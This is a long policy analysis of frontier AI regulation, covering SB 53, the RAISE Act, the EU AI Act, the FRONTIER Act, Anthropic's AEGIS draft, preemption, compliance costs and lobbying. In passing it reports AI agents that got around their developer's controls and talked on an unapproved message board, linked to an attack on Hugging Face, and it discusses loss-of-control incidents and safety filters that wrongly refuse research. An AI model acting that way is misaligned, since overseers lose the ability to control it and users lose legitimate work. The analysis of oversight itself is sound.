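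| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with yearly revenue above $500 million | The same | Developers of models posing systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
| Harm threshold | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same | No number |
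| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it; publish summaries of risk assessments | The same, plus registration | Test the model, assess and reduce its risks, and keep it secure |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
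| Stop power | None | None over a registered developer | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

The laws differ most in their fines. For a company just above California's revenue threshold, the state's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue. The European maximum for the same company is at least 15 times as high, and it rises with the company's revenue.

New York's lawmakers tightened a few of California's terms. A developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. The 72 hours for reporting an incident begin when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that one has happened, so it can't delay the deadline by taking longer to reach a firm conclusion. New York also assigns oversight to an office inside its Department of Financial Services, which already supervises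 banks, and charges the large developers for the office's running costs.

A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement, which it must renew every two years. The statement lists the company's owners and contacts for officials. The state therefore has some power over a company that refuses to register, but none over a registered company whose model is dangerous.

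Illinois passed SB 315 shortly before federal lawmakers published their first draft in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). Its main addition is a yearly compliance audit, beginning in 2028. This is a real step beyond California's law because someone other than the developer will check compliance. But the audit checks whether a company follows its own framework, so a company can pass by faithfully following a weak one.

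### Who decides how safe is safe enough

Neither California's law nor New York's sets a level of safety that developers must meet. A developer chooses its own danger thresholds, decides which safeguards they require, and judges before release whether those safeguards are adequate. It must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, but on a plain reading it could comply by stating that it doesn't use any. If it changes its safety framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and the reasons for the change. Neither law requires developers to monitor their users.

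Legislators in both states had earlier tried to set a standard. California's SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and required them to be able to shut the model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024 and signed the milder SB 53 in September 2025, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. He had objected in part that SB 1047 covered only the largest models, which is also true of SB 53.

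New York's legislature passed a similar ban on unreasonably risky releases in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on the understanding that lawmakers would amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It replaced the whole text, removing the ban and cutting the maximum fine from $30 million to $3 million.

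There is a decent case for the weaker laws. An "unreasonable risk" standard would have left developers guessing what a court might later consider unreasonable, when the best laboratory trial was inconclusive on whether AI models help novices at all. A published framework at least gives officials something to study before they write a standard. But the weaker laws leave a developer with bad judgment free to act on it, provided it has described that judgment accurately.

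The EU's AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks. They can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025. A company that signs the code's safety chapter sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, explains them to the European Commission's AI Office, which can reject them, and promises not to proceed with a model that fails them. Meta refused to sign the code, but the Act still applies to it.

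The EU's rules also cover more models because their computing threshold is lower. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), which compares state bills with rules abroad, warns that disagreements over definitions and scope have often delayed legislation.

### What enforcement has shown

After eleven months of SB 53, outsiders know very little about how it works in practice, mainly because the statute exempts incident reports from California's public-records law. The state's Office of Emergency Services must publish an aggregated, anonymized summary each year, but only from 1 January 2027, so the public does not yet know how many reports, if any, developers have filed in 2026. New York's first summary is due a year later.

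Keeping these reports secret has a purpose, since a detailed account of how a model escaped its controls might help someone make it happen again. But California's summary need not even include a count of reports by developer, which would reveal no such details.

The clearest allegation of a breach of SB 53 came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as having "High" cyber capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level against a model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. If so, OpenAI had failed to follow its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

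OpenAI replied that its framework called for those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it did not think this one could. It admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said it was confident that it had complied with the law. No court appears to have ruled on the allegation.

The case shows how a law of this kind can be weak even when someone is checking compliance. The dispute is about what OpenAI meant by a phrase it wrote itself. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives every developer a reason to write vaguely, and OpenAI could lose at most $1 million for a single violation. However, a watchdog group could compare the release with a published commitment and make the company answer within days. Before SB 53, OpenAI could have called the framework a statement of its intentions and said nothing more.

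The attack on Hugging Face exposed a larger gap in the reporting rules. SB 53 lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of them, theft of a model's weights and loss of control, count only if somebody is hurt or killed, and a third requires that a catastrophic risk has come to pass. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody, which leaves the fourth, in which a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' exchanges on an unapproved message board might qualify, but a company's lawyers could easily argue that they don't. OpenAI therefore may not have had to report the most alarming incident of the year. New York copied these definitions.

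California still sued OpenAI over that attack in November. Besides SB 53, the attorney general can use the state's general laws on business conduct. In the EU, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models only since 2 August 2026, and models that were on the European market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until August 2027.

### How Washington stopped two models without a new law

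On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme that asks developers for early access to their models, so that the government can examine them before release. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the order came two days before the first House draft.

Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic halted access to two of its models, citing US export controls. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June and access resumed the next day, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block*. The stated ground was export law rather than a law on AI safety. Export law gives the Commerce Department power over which foreign buyers and countries may receive sensitive technology, but it has no test for whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

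Export law also gives the government unusually wide discretion. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions under it from the ordinary rules on public notice and court review. The department could therefore act against a developer without first publishing its evidence, and the developer would have few ways to challenge the decision.

Both sides of the argument can cite this episode, because it shows that the United States already has something close to stop power and can use it fast, and also why a company might fear that power. The administration had barred Anthropic from the Pentagon in February, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, so an outsider could not easily tell whether the action was a safety measure or a continuation of the quarrel. A statute with a defined trigger and a hearing would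 make that easier to judge.

The week after the halt began, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI concluded that what he calls the Fable incident, after the model Claude Fable 5, clearly showed that the country needs to deal with the national security risks of such models "in a transparent, legally sound, and democratically legitimate way". He thought the June draft from the House was the first serious attempt to do so, but that Congress should not pass it as written.

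### The FRONTIER Act

That draft was the Great American AI Act, a 269-page text by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. They split it into 11 bills because it would have gone to as many as eight House committees, as Saxena explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). The provisions on catastrophic risk became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors.

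The bill has three tiers. Any company that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on it and disclose critical safety incidents. A "large" developer, one that has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years, must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the Commerce Department and undergo a yearly compliance audit. A "very large" developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, must also retain a licensed evaluator for continuing assessment.

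The spending test is meant to cover companies that train powerful models before they have much to sell. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the gap in the earlier draft the "Ilya loophole", after Ilya Sutskever, whose company Safe Superintelligence is worth billions and has published almost nothing. The bill only partly closes this gap. A company with no revenue would have to publish reports about its model and disclose incidents, but it could spend $20 billion without having to provide a safety framework.

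The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require reporting of a much wider range of incidents than California does. Under the bill, loss of control of a model is an incident whether or not anybody is hurt, and so is unauthorized access to its weights. The attack on Hugging Face would almost certainly have qualified as an incident.

The evaluator has a harder job than a compliance auditor because it must judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The two states avoided that judgment and stopped at checking whether developers keep their promises. The bill also gives the evaluator a reason to be strict. The Commerce Department must revoke the evaluator's license if models it has verified prove inadequately protected, unless the evaluator had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer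 ignored. This addresses part of the worry about the White House accord, which lets a company choose the least demanding auditor.

The definition of "acceptable" is strange, though, because it lets a more useful model expose the public to more danger. Safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model in the invented economic example carried an expected loss of $1 billion a year. If its users gained $50 billion a year from it, it would pass without any further safeguard, even the one that would save more than it cost. A better test would be whether each available safeguard is worth its cost.

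The evaluator would also need an estimate of the danger, and the experts and forecasters surveyed about the laboratory trial gave answers that differed by a factor of 200 or more, so two honest evaluators could reach opposite verdicts on the same model. The department must write rules for licensing evaluators within 180 days and could use them to narrow the range, which Congress had declined to do.

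Officials could raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. If dangerous models come to need less computing power, as even Anthropic expects they may, the department would need Congress to lower the computing threshold. California's lawmakers at least ordered a yearly review of their definitions, the first due by 1 January 2027.

### Who could stop a model

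Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes an emergency power that would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, renewable only on a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Ignoring an order could bring a fine of up to $10 million per violation per day, and doing so willfully would be a crime.

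The word "imminent" may limit very little in this bill, although it sounds strict, as it did in OpenAI's standard for calling the police. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable risk of mass harm. Read literally, the definition covers a present risk of a future attack, so a model that could help someone make a pathogen next year would qualify today. That reading would make it easier for a secretary to act in time, but also to target a company they disliked.

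Under Anthropic's draft, called the AEGIS Act, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. To suspend the model, the department would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington. CNA reports that no other department, agency or officer could suspend a model. The FRONTIER Act has a similar clause, but it makes the secretary's power exclusive only when the ground is imminent catastrophic risk, so an export restriction based on another ground might still be allowed.

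The judge is a sensible safeguard against political misuse, and probably a smaller obstacle than it looks, since federal courts can issue a temporary order within days and sometimes within hours. The list of dangers is a more serious limit. As reported, it covers only risks from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. It omits chemical weapons such as nerve agents, which both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act cover. Bullock called Anthropic's draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

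The table adds two other bills with some form of stop power.

| Proposal | Who evaluates | Who can stop a model | What must happen first |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Private evaluators with a federal license | The commerce secretary | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's AEGIS draft | Private evaluators on a federal register | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | A finding of imminent risk from one of three dangers |
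| AI Kill Switch Act | Federal inspectors, after an order | The homeland security secretary | A loss of control, or at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage from unintended AI conduct |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | The Energy Department | Nobody needs to: release without compliance is unlawful | Training with more than 10^26 operations |

The AI Kill Switch Act has the lowest casualty threshold of these proposals, but it counts deaths that have already occurred. Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that officials could order a company to cut off users, disable one capability or shut the whole system down, in proportion to the danger. Most of the triggers concern a model that disobeys, so a model that followed a poisoner's instructions might not set off any of them until people had died. The bill also covers only systems that a company runs for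 its customers. This excludes open-weight models on people's own computers, which no stop order would reach anyway.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed the Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. Of the four bills, only this one would have the government test the models itself. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and weights on request, and would be penalized $1 million a day for releasing a model without complying. Some of the tests could be classified, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) quotes Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, calling the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". That description is fair, and whether it is a criticism depends on how good the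 government's tests would be. The bill would also have the department study nationalizing AI systems, a provision unlikely to win over many Republicans.

Hawley also backs the AI LEAD Act, which would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over harm that reasonable care would have prevented. The bill would settle whether ChatGPT is a product, which OpenAI disputes in the Tumbler Ridge cases, saying it is a service.

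More bills are being prepared. Senate Republican leader John Thune has drafted a bill on catastrophic risks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. In November, three House members from both parties released an outline of a SAFE AI Act, according to Lau and colleagues.

None of the four bills in the table would require developers to search users' conversations for signs of planned attacks. The Kill Switch Act would require the technical means to block suspicious accounts, but only for use in an emergency. Although Congress is debating developer oversight, the bills contain almost nothing about what a company should do when it finds an alarming conversation, which is the issue raised by the Tumbler Ridge case.

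### Preemption

Most of the dispute has been over how a federal law would affect the state laws. Supporters of one national rule argue that a model is the same in California as in New York, and that 50 different laws would cost developers money without making it any safer. Erin Houchin, one of the Republican sponsors, warned that the United States could fall behind China "through a patchwork of fifty different state laws".

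So far, the California and New York laws are largely consistent. They use the same definitions, the same casualty threshold and nearly the same list of topics for a safety framework. Both also let the state accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least as strict. A company that met New York's 72-hour deadline would also meet California's ordinary deadline. This could change quickly if a dozen states wrote their own laws, so companies have reason to worry about a patchwork, but the burden they describe is mostly in the future.

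The White House first tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. After the Senate voted 99 to 1 in 2025 to drop a moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, Trump signed an order that December creating a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. The order also threatened to withhold broadband money from states whose AI laws the administration considered onerous. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) puts the whole broadband program at $42.5 billion. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a federal regulatory scheme preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflict.

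Alan Butler, who runs the privacy group EPIC, answers that neither the president nor an agency can cancel a state's law. His position has a strong legal basis. Under the Constitution, federal statutes override state ones, but an executive order is not a statute, and an agency can displace state law only within the powers Congress has given it. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that no court had settled the matter by the end of November. Even without a ruling, pressure can lead a state to change its law. Colorado, whose law dealt mainly with discrimination rather than mass casualties, replaced it with a milder one in May after xAI and the Justice Department sued.

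The administration's framework of 20 March also asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would displace state laws imposing undue burdens but keep general state laws, such as those protecting children and consumers. According to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026), the framework explicitly opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. The FRONTIER Act would give a new official in the Commerce Department the power to write rules and license evaluators. This office would be narrower than the kind of body the White House opposed, but it is probably not what the White House had in mind.

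The proposed federal preemption of state AI laws has narrowed with each draft in Congress. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the June text would have preempted for three years any state law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. The July bill would preempt state laws on only three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. It still targets the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Public Knowledge, a consumer group, objected to the June version but now supports the bill, according to a statement from Rep. Lori Trahan.

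The July text would have given Californians more regulation than it took away. Its federal duties include audits, which SB 53 does not require, and it sets fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. State attorneys general could opt in to enforce the federal duties. Critics resisted the bill for other reasons. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* points out that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation. SB 53 protects whistleblowers, who are among the few sources of information its enforcers have.

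The federal frameworks and audits would also not be due until a year after enactment. If preemption took effect at once, developers could spend most of that year with neither the state nor the federal duties. The Institute for Security and Technology makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's plan for a federal law. It warns against displacing state law before the federal tests are ready, because the plan's most important requirements depend on evaluation methods that "do not yet exist".

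Anthropic's draft would displace state rules on the same three subjects. The company had written in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", which is consistent with the draft if the draft qualifies as a strong law.

On 19 November, Trahan proposed reversing the clause so that the federal law would displace weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, an approach she calls floor preemption. Her revision would also widen incident reporting and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte has not agreed to the revision.

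A federal floor would leave states free to experiment, but somebody would have to decide what "more protective" means. If a state required reports within 24 hours but only after a death, while the federal law allowed a week but covered every loss of control, neither law would be plainly stronger. If a state required a biology filter so broad that it blocked vaccine research, a judge might call the requirement more protective even though it could lead to more deaths overall. A floor would also give up much of the uniformity that companies want from a federal law, which is their main reason for supporting one.

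### After the election

The FRONTIER Act expires if it has not passed when the new Congress begins in January, and its sponsors would then have to introduce it again. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November, and that the pieces of the original draft might be combined for a floor vote in December.

Democrats will then have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They could pass Trahan's version in the House without Republican votes, and Lau and colleagues report that she may go ahead without Obernolte. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to join. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers, which means at least 31 Republicans in a full House and 11 in the Senate.

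The obvious compromise, and roughly the one in the July bill, is to give the White House real preemption of state laws in exchange for real evaluators and the power to order a stop. The election has made that compromise less attractive to Democrats. They gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more states, so many of the state laws a federal statute might displace would now be Democratic ones. The same results give Republicans who dislike state regulation a reason to settle sooner.

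Meanwhile, the three state laws remain in place. New York's takes effect on 1 January, when California must begin publishing its summaries of incident reports.

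## Compliance costs and regulatory capture

Opponents of these laws object that compliance would be expensive, especially for small companies, and that the largest developers would shape the rules to suit themselves. The objections are connected, because a rule can shut out small competitors only if it costs enough to hurt them.

### What compliance would cost

Most published estimates of compliance costs concern other kinds of AI law. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost another €3,000 to €7,500. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank with industry funding, used the Commission's research to estimate a total cost to the European economy of €31 billion over five years. Some of the researchers behind the Commission's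 research disputed the Center's reading of it. All these figures cover uses such as screening job applicants, because legislators added the duties for general-purpose models later.

Economists working for the state expected California's new privacy rules on cybersecurity, risk assessments and automated decisions to cost businesses about $3.4 billion in the first year, according to *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025). But California's privacy law covers 52,326 businesses, and very few companies train frontier models.

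The closest official estimate of compliance costs for frontier developers comes from a rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden, which would have required them to report to it every quarter. The department expected the reporting to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. At the $100.61 an hour that California's economists assumed for lawyers, that would cost each company about $33,500 a year. Industry groups called the department's estimate far too low, and the head of a cryptocurrency payments company put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500. Official estimates of this kind can be far off. In a 2018 review of 200 of them, federal auditors found one that was up to $270 million too low and another that was more than 12 million hours too high.

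Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, instead asked ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers and estimate the hours. For the Commerce Department's rule, they estimated 280, 1,140 and 380 hours respectively. He concludes that official figures are probably too low, though he calls all the estimates "heroic". However, ChatGPT's estimate for the Commerce rule was below the official figure, as was its entire range for the first year of California's automated-decision rules.

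In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (2025), he applied the same method to New York's RAISE Act. The models estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. These estimates were based on the stricter bill of June 2025, which by his account also required outside audits, so complying with the enacted law should take less time. At the lawyers' rate above, 2,810 hours would cost about $283,000. Even if compliance took ten times as long and cost $500 an hour, the total would be about $14 million.

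Those hours cover paperwork but not safeguards, which can cost far more. Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that filters against biological weapons accounted for close to 5% of the cost of running some of Anthropic's models. At that rate, a company spending $10 billion a year to run its models would spend about $500 million on filters. Anthropic's newer filter design should cut that cost sharply. Two laboratory trials a year like the one on novices would add about $3.8 million, although several developers could share the expense.

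A law adds to a company's costs only if it requires something the company would not otherwise do. *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks* (Albergotti, 2025) reports that Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025, arguing that it would formalize what the leading developers already did. If that is right, the law costs those developers little, but it also does little for safety beyond making it harder for them to stop these practices.

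OpenAI warned at the time that the bill could become the "CEQA of AI innovation", referring to the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. That law began as a requirement to study a project's environmental effects, but opponents of new housing have since used it to delay construction for years with lawsuits. The comparison is fair in that estimates of paperwork can miss a law's main cost. But private parties can sue under CEQA, whereas only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. The comparison would fit a frontier law much better if it let any competitor or campaign group sue over an inadequate safety framework.

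### Small developers

Much of the cost of compliance is fixed. A company has to write a safety framework, run the tests and deal with evaluators whether it has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Suppose this costs $10 million a year, which is high for the laws now in force but plausible for one that required continuing outside evaluation. That is 2% of revenue for a company that takes in $500 million, and 0.025% for one that takes in $40 billion. The smaller company might otherwise have spent the money on 20 or 30 engineers.

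The $10 million a year would hardly affect Anthropic's finances. The company's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*, or $10 million roughly every 80 minutes. It made an operating loss that quarter, but a quarter's share of the $10 million would have been less than half of one percent of that loss.

This is why legislators exempt smaller companies from the heaviest duties. SB 53 does so for companies with less than $500 million in yearly revenue, and the FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The computing threshold exempts far more companies. The early RAISE bill covered models that cost at least $100 million to train, and a company that can pay for such a model can probably afford a few compliance staff. Most AI start-ups build products on other companies' models and would have no duties under these laws.

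A sharp revenue threshold can penalize a company for growing slightly past it. If a company's revenue rises from $490 million to $510 million and it keeps 30% of the increase as profit, it gains $6 million but then owes $10 million in compliance costs. Few frontier developers would hold back growth for that reason, since they hope to become many times larger. Phasing in the duties as revenue rises would remove most of the problem.

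The exemption is harder to justify on safety grounds. A company's revenue does not affect how useful its model is to a poisoner. A small company also has less to lose in a lawsuit, so a revenue threshold exempts the companies that liability deters least. According to Baker Botts, Anthropic's proposal reduces this gap by also covering developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, but a model that costs less to develop could still be exempt. A government could instead cover every sufficiently capable model and pay to evaluate those from small companies. If evaluations cost $10 million a year per company, covering five companies would cost the public $50 million a year.

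### Delay, lost research and China

Delay could cost much more than compliance work. In June 2026, export controls forced Anthropic to halt access to two models for 19 days. Its revenue that quarter was $11.6 billion, or about $127 million a day. If the halt cut daily revenue by a tenth, which is only a guess, the company lost about $240 million, 24 times the yearly compliance cost in the example. Customers who had built their work around the models also lost time.

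The risk of delay differs between bills. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill comes close to making developers wait for government approval before each release, while the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's AEGIS draft would not. The June halt also happened when there was no federal frontier AI law, so self-regulation did not prevent Anthropic's delay.

Safeguards can also obstruct legitimate research. If filters took ten minutes a week from each of 100,000 life scientists, the loss would equal the work of more than 400 full-time researchers. The compliance estimates above exclude this loss because developers do not bear it. The leading developers already run such filters voluntarily, so some of this loss would occur without a law. A law would increase the loss if it punished only dangerous answers, and could reduce it if it also limited wrongful refusals or required quick access for vetted laboratories.

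The claim that compliance costs would let Chinese companies catch up is weak, because those costs are tiny compared with what developers spend on computing. Anthropic alone has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing power, equipment leases and data centers. Chinese developers are regulated too. Since 2023, many have had to pass a security assessment before offering a chatbot to the public, although the authorities care at least as much about political content as about weapons.

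A long delay is more serious. If Chinese open-weight models are four to seven months behind in cyber skills, as the UK AI Security Institute estimated in July, a 45-day suspension of the leading American model would use up between a fifth and more than a third of that lead. Other American developers would continue their work unless the order also covered them. Whether the delay would be justified depends on what the suspended model could do. If the government found that the model could help amateurs spread a disease, it would gain little by allowing the model's release to stay ahead of China, since the disease would also reach Americans.

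### How capture works

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the classic account of capture, argues that an industry generally acquires its regulation and that governments design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. A rule can help a few firms a great deal while costing each member of the public very little. Suppose a weak AI rule saved five developers $100 million a year each and imposed an expected loss of $500 million a year on the public. Each developer would have reason to spend millions lobbying for the rule, while the average American would lose about $1.50 a year, too little to make reading the bill worthwhile.

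Stigler's examples include the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new major airlines since its creation in 1938. Regulatory capture can end, as it did when Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978, but by then passengers had paid higher fares for 40 years.

Regulators also depend on the industry for knowledge. Officials who want to know whether a filter can be evaded must usually ask the company that built it, and people who understand the answer can earn far more there than in government. Semafor reports that AI companies and advocacy groups have commented on the unpublished Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. According to Newsquawk, unnamed sources told Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put the bill on hold. If the sources are right, a company the bill would regulate was able to delay it, which should worry people whatever changes Anthropic wanted.

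*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei et al., 2024) reports interviews with 17 experts on AI policy about industry influence in the United States. Fifteen described companies setting the agenda, 13 described direct advocacy, and ten described influence over academic research. The experts mostly worried that capture would produce weak rules or none, rather than strict rules that kept competitors out. On this view, an industry can capture policy by defeating a law as well as by writing one. These are opinions from a small sample, and they predate the fights over SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act.

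### Lobbying and election money

OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. The companies' own filings total $5.79 million, and Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the difference to different accounting methods. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, the most of any large technology company, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026).

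The growth in Anthropic's lobbying spending stands out because the company wants more regulation than most of its competitors do. It spent $3.53 million in the first half of the year, nearly three times as much as a year earlier, while OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million (both figures are from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). By the end of September, Anthropic's total was $5.64 million and OpenAI's was $3.75 million, according to the filings. The spending also covered issues other than safety law. Anthropic lobbied on children's online safety, export controls and electricity prices, and OpenAI on antitrust protection for companies that share information with each other. Such protection could help competitors warn each other about a dangerous user, but they might also use it to agree on how little to spend on safeguards.

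Election spending was much larger. Leading the Future, a network of political committees that favors light federal regulation, started in August 2025. Its main donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. The network says it raised $125 million in 2025, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Its opponent, Public First, wants stricter rules and has received money from Anthropic and Amodei. Public First spent more than $63 million on the midterms and Leading the Future at least $54 million, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

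The most expensive contest was a Democratic primary in New York, where Alex Bores, who wrote the RAISE Act, was running for Congress. Sledge (2026) calculates in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the two networks spent $21.3 million for and against him. He lost, and a state legislator considering a similar law could conclude that writing one risks well-funded opposition in a later campaign. But Leading the Future lost a planned second gift of $25 million, which Brockman dropped after protests from OpenAI's employees. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested races in the general election.

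Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, of whom 41 won, compared with ten of Public First's 17. The difference is weak evidence of the groups' influence, because many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. Candidates also don't always adopt the positions of the groups that back them. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI rules that its funders opposed.

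Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI Action, told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The figures for the two networks contradict him, but his claim is closer to the truth if personal donations are included. Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million and Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, in both cases mainly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Donors like these have many interests besides AI safety, so nobody can say how much of the money was given because of it.

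Anthropic's gifts are similarly hard to classify. Earle's *New York Post* article *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, which passed $3 million to a committee supporting Bores. Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money in elections. Both accounts can be true if the $3 million came from other donors, but a restricted gift still frees a group to spend its other money on campaigns.

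Money is more effective at stopping laws than at passing them, because a bill must pass every stage from committee to the president's desk, while its opponents need to block it at only one. Supporters of developer self-regulation therefore need less money than supporters of a law.

### Anthropic drafts a law for itself

On 16 October, *Politico* published the AEGIS draft that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. Anthropic had written the draft and would be bound by the law, which looks like a clear case of regulatory capture. Yet the draft's harshest critics were people who had sided with Anthropic in earlier disputes.

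*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Calvin objected that it seemed to stop states from suspending a dangerous model, leaving that power only to the federal government, and made the federal power very hard to use. The Commerce Department would have to show why nothing short of a suspension would prevent the catastrophe. The judge would not defer to the department's view and would have to consider the harm that an order would do to the developer. The draft does not require the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model running. Calvin concluded that passing it would leave the public less protected than under existing law.

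Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, writes that under the bill the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model. Since the bill would also preempt state laws on the subject, only Congress could strengthen the rules. Bores pointed out that Anthropic's June framework opposed preemption unless the federal law at least matched the framework's strongest measures, and he thought the draft did not.

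Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, responded on X, and thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes much of his response. Cimino said that congressional offices had asked what Anthropic's framework would look like as a bill. He said the casualty threshold came directly from California law, but that it was probably time to re-evaluate it. He defended a demanding court test because the power to halt a model is open to abuse, but agreed that the test could not be so strict that the power was never used. He also said the draft left the government's export controls in place. That is hard to reconcile with the reported clause barring any other agency from suspending a model, so the wording needs fixing even if Anthropic intended to leave those controls in place.

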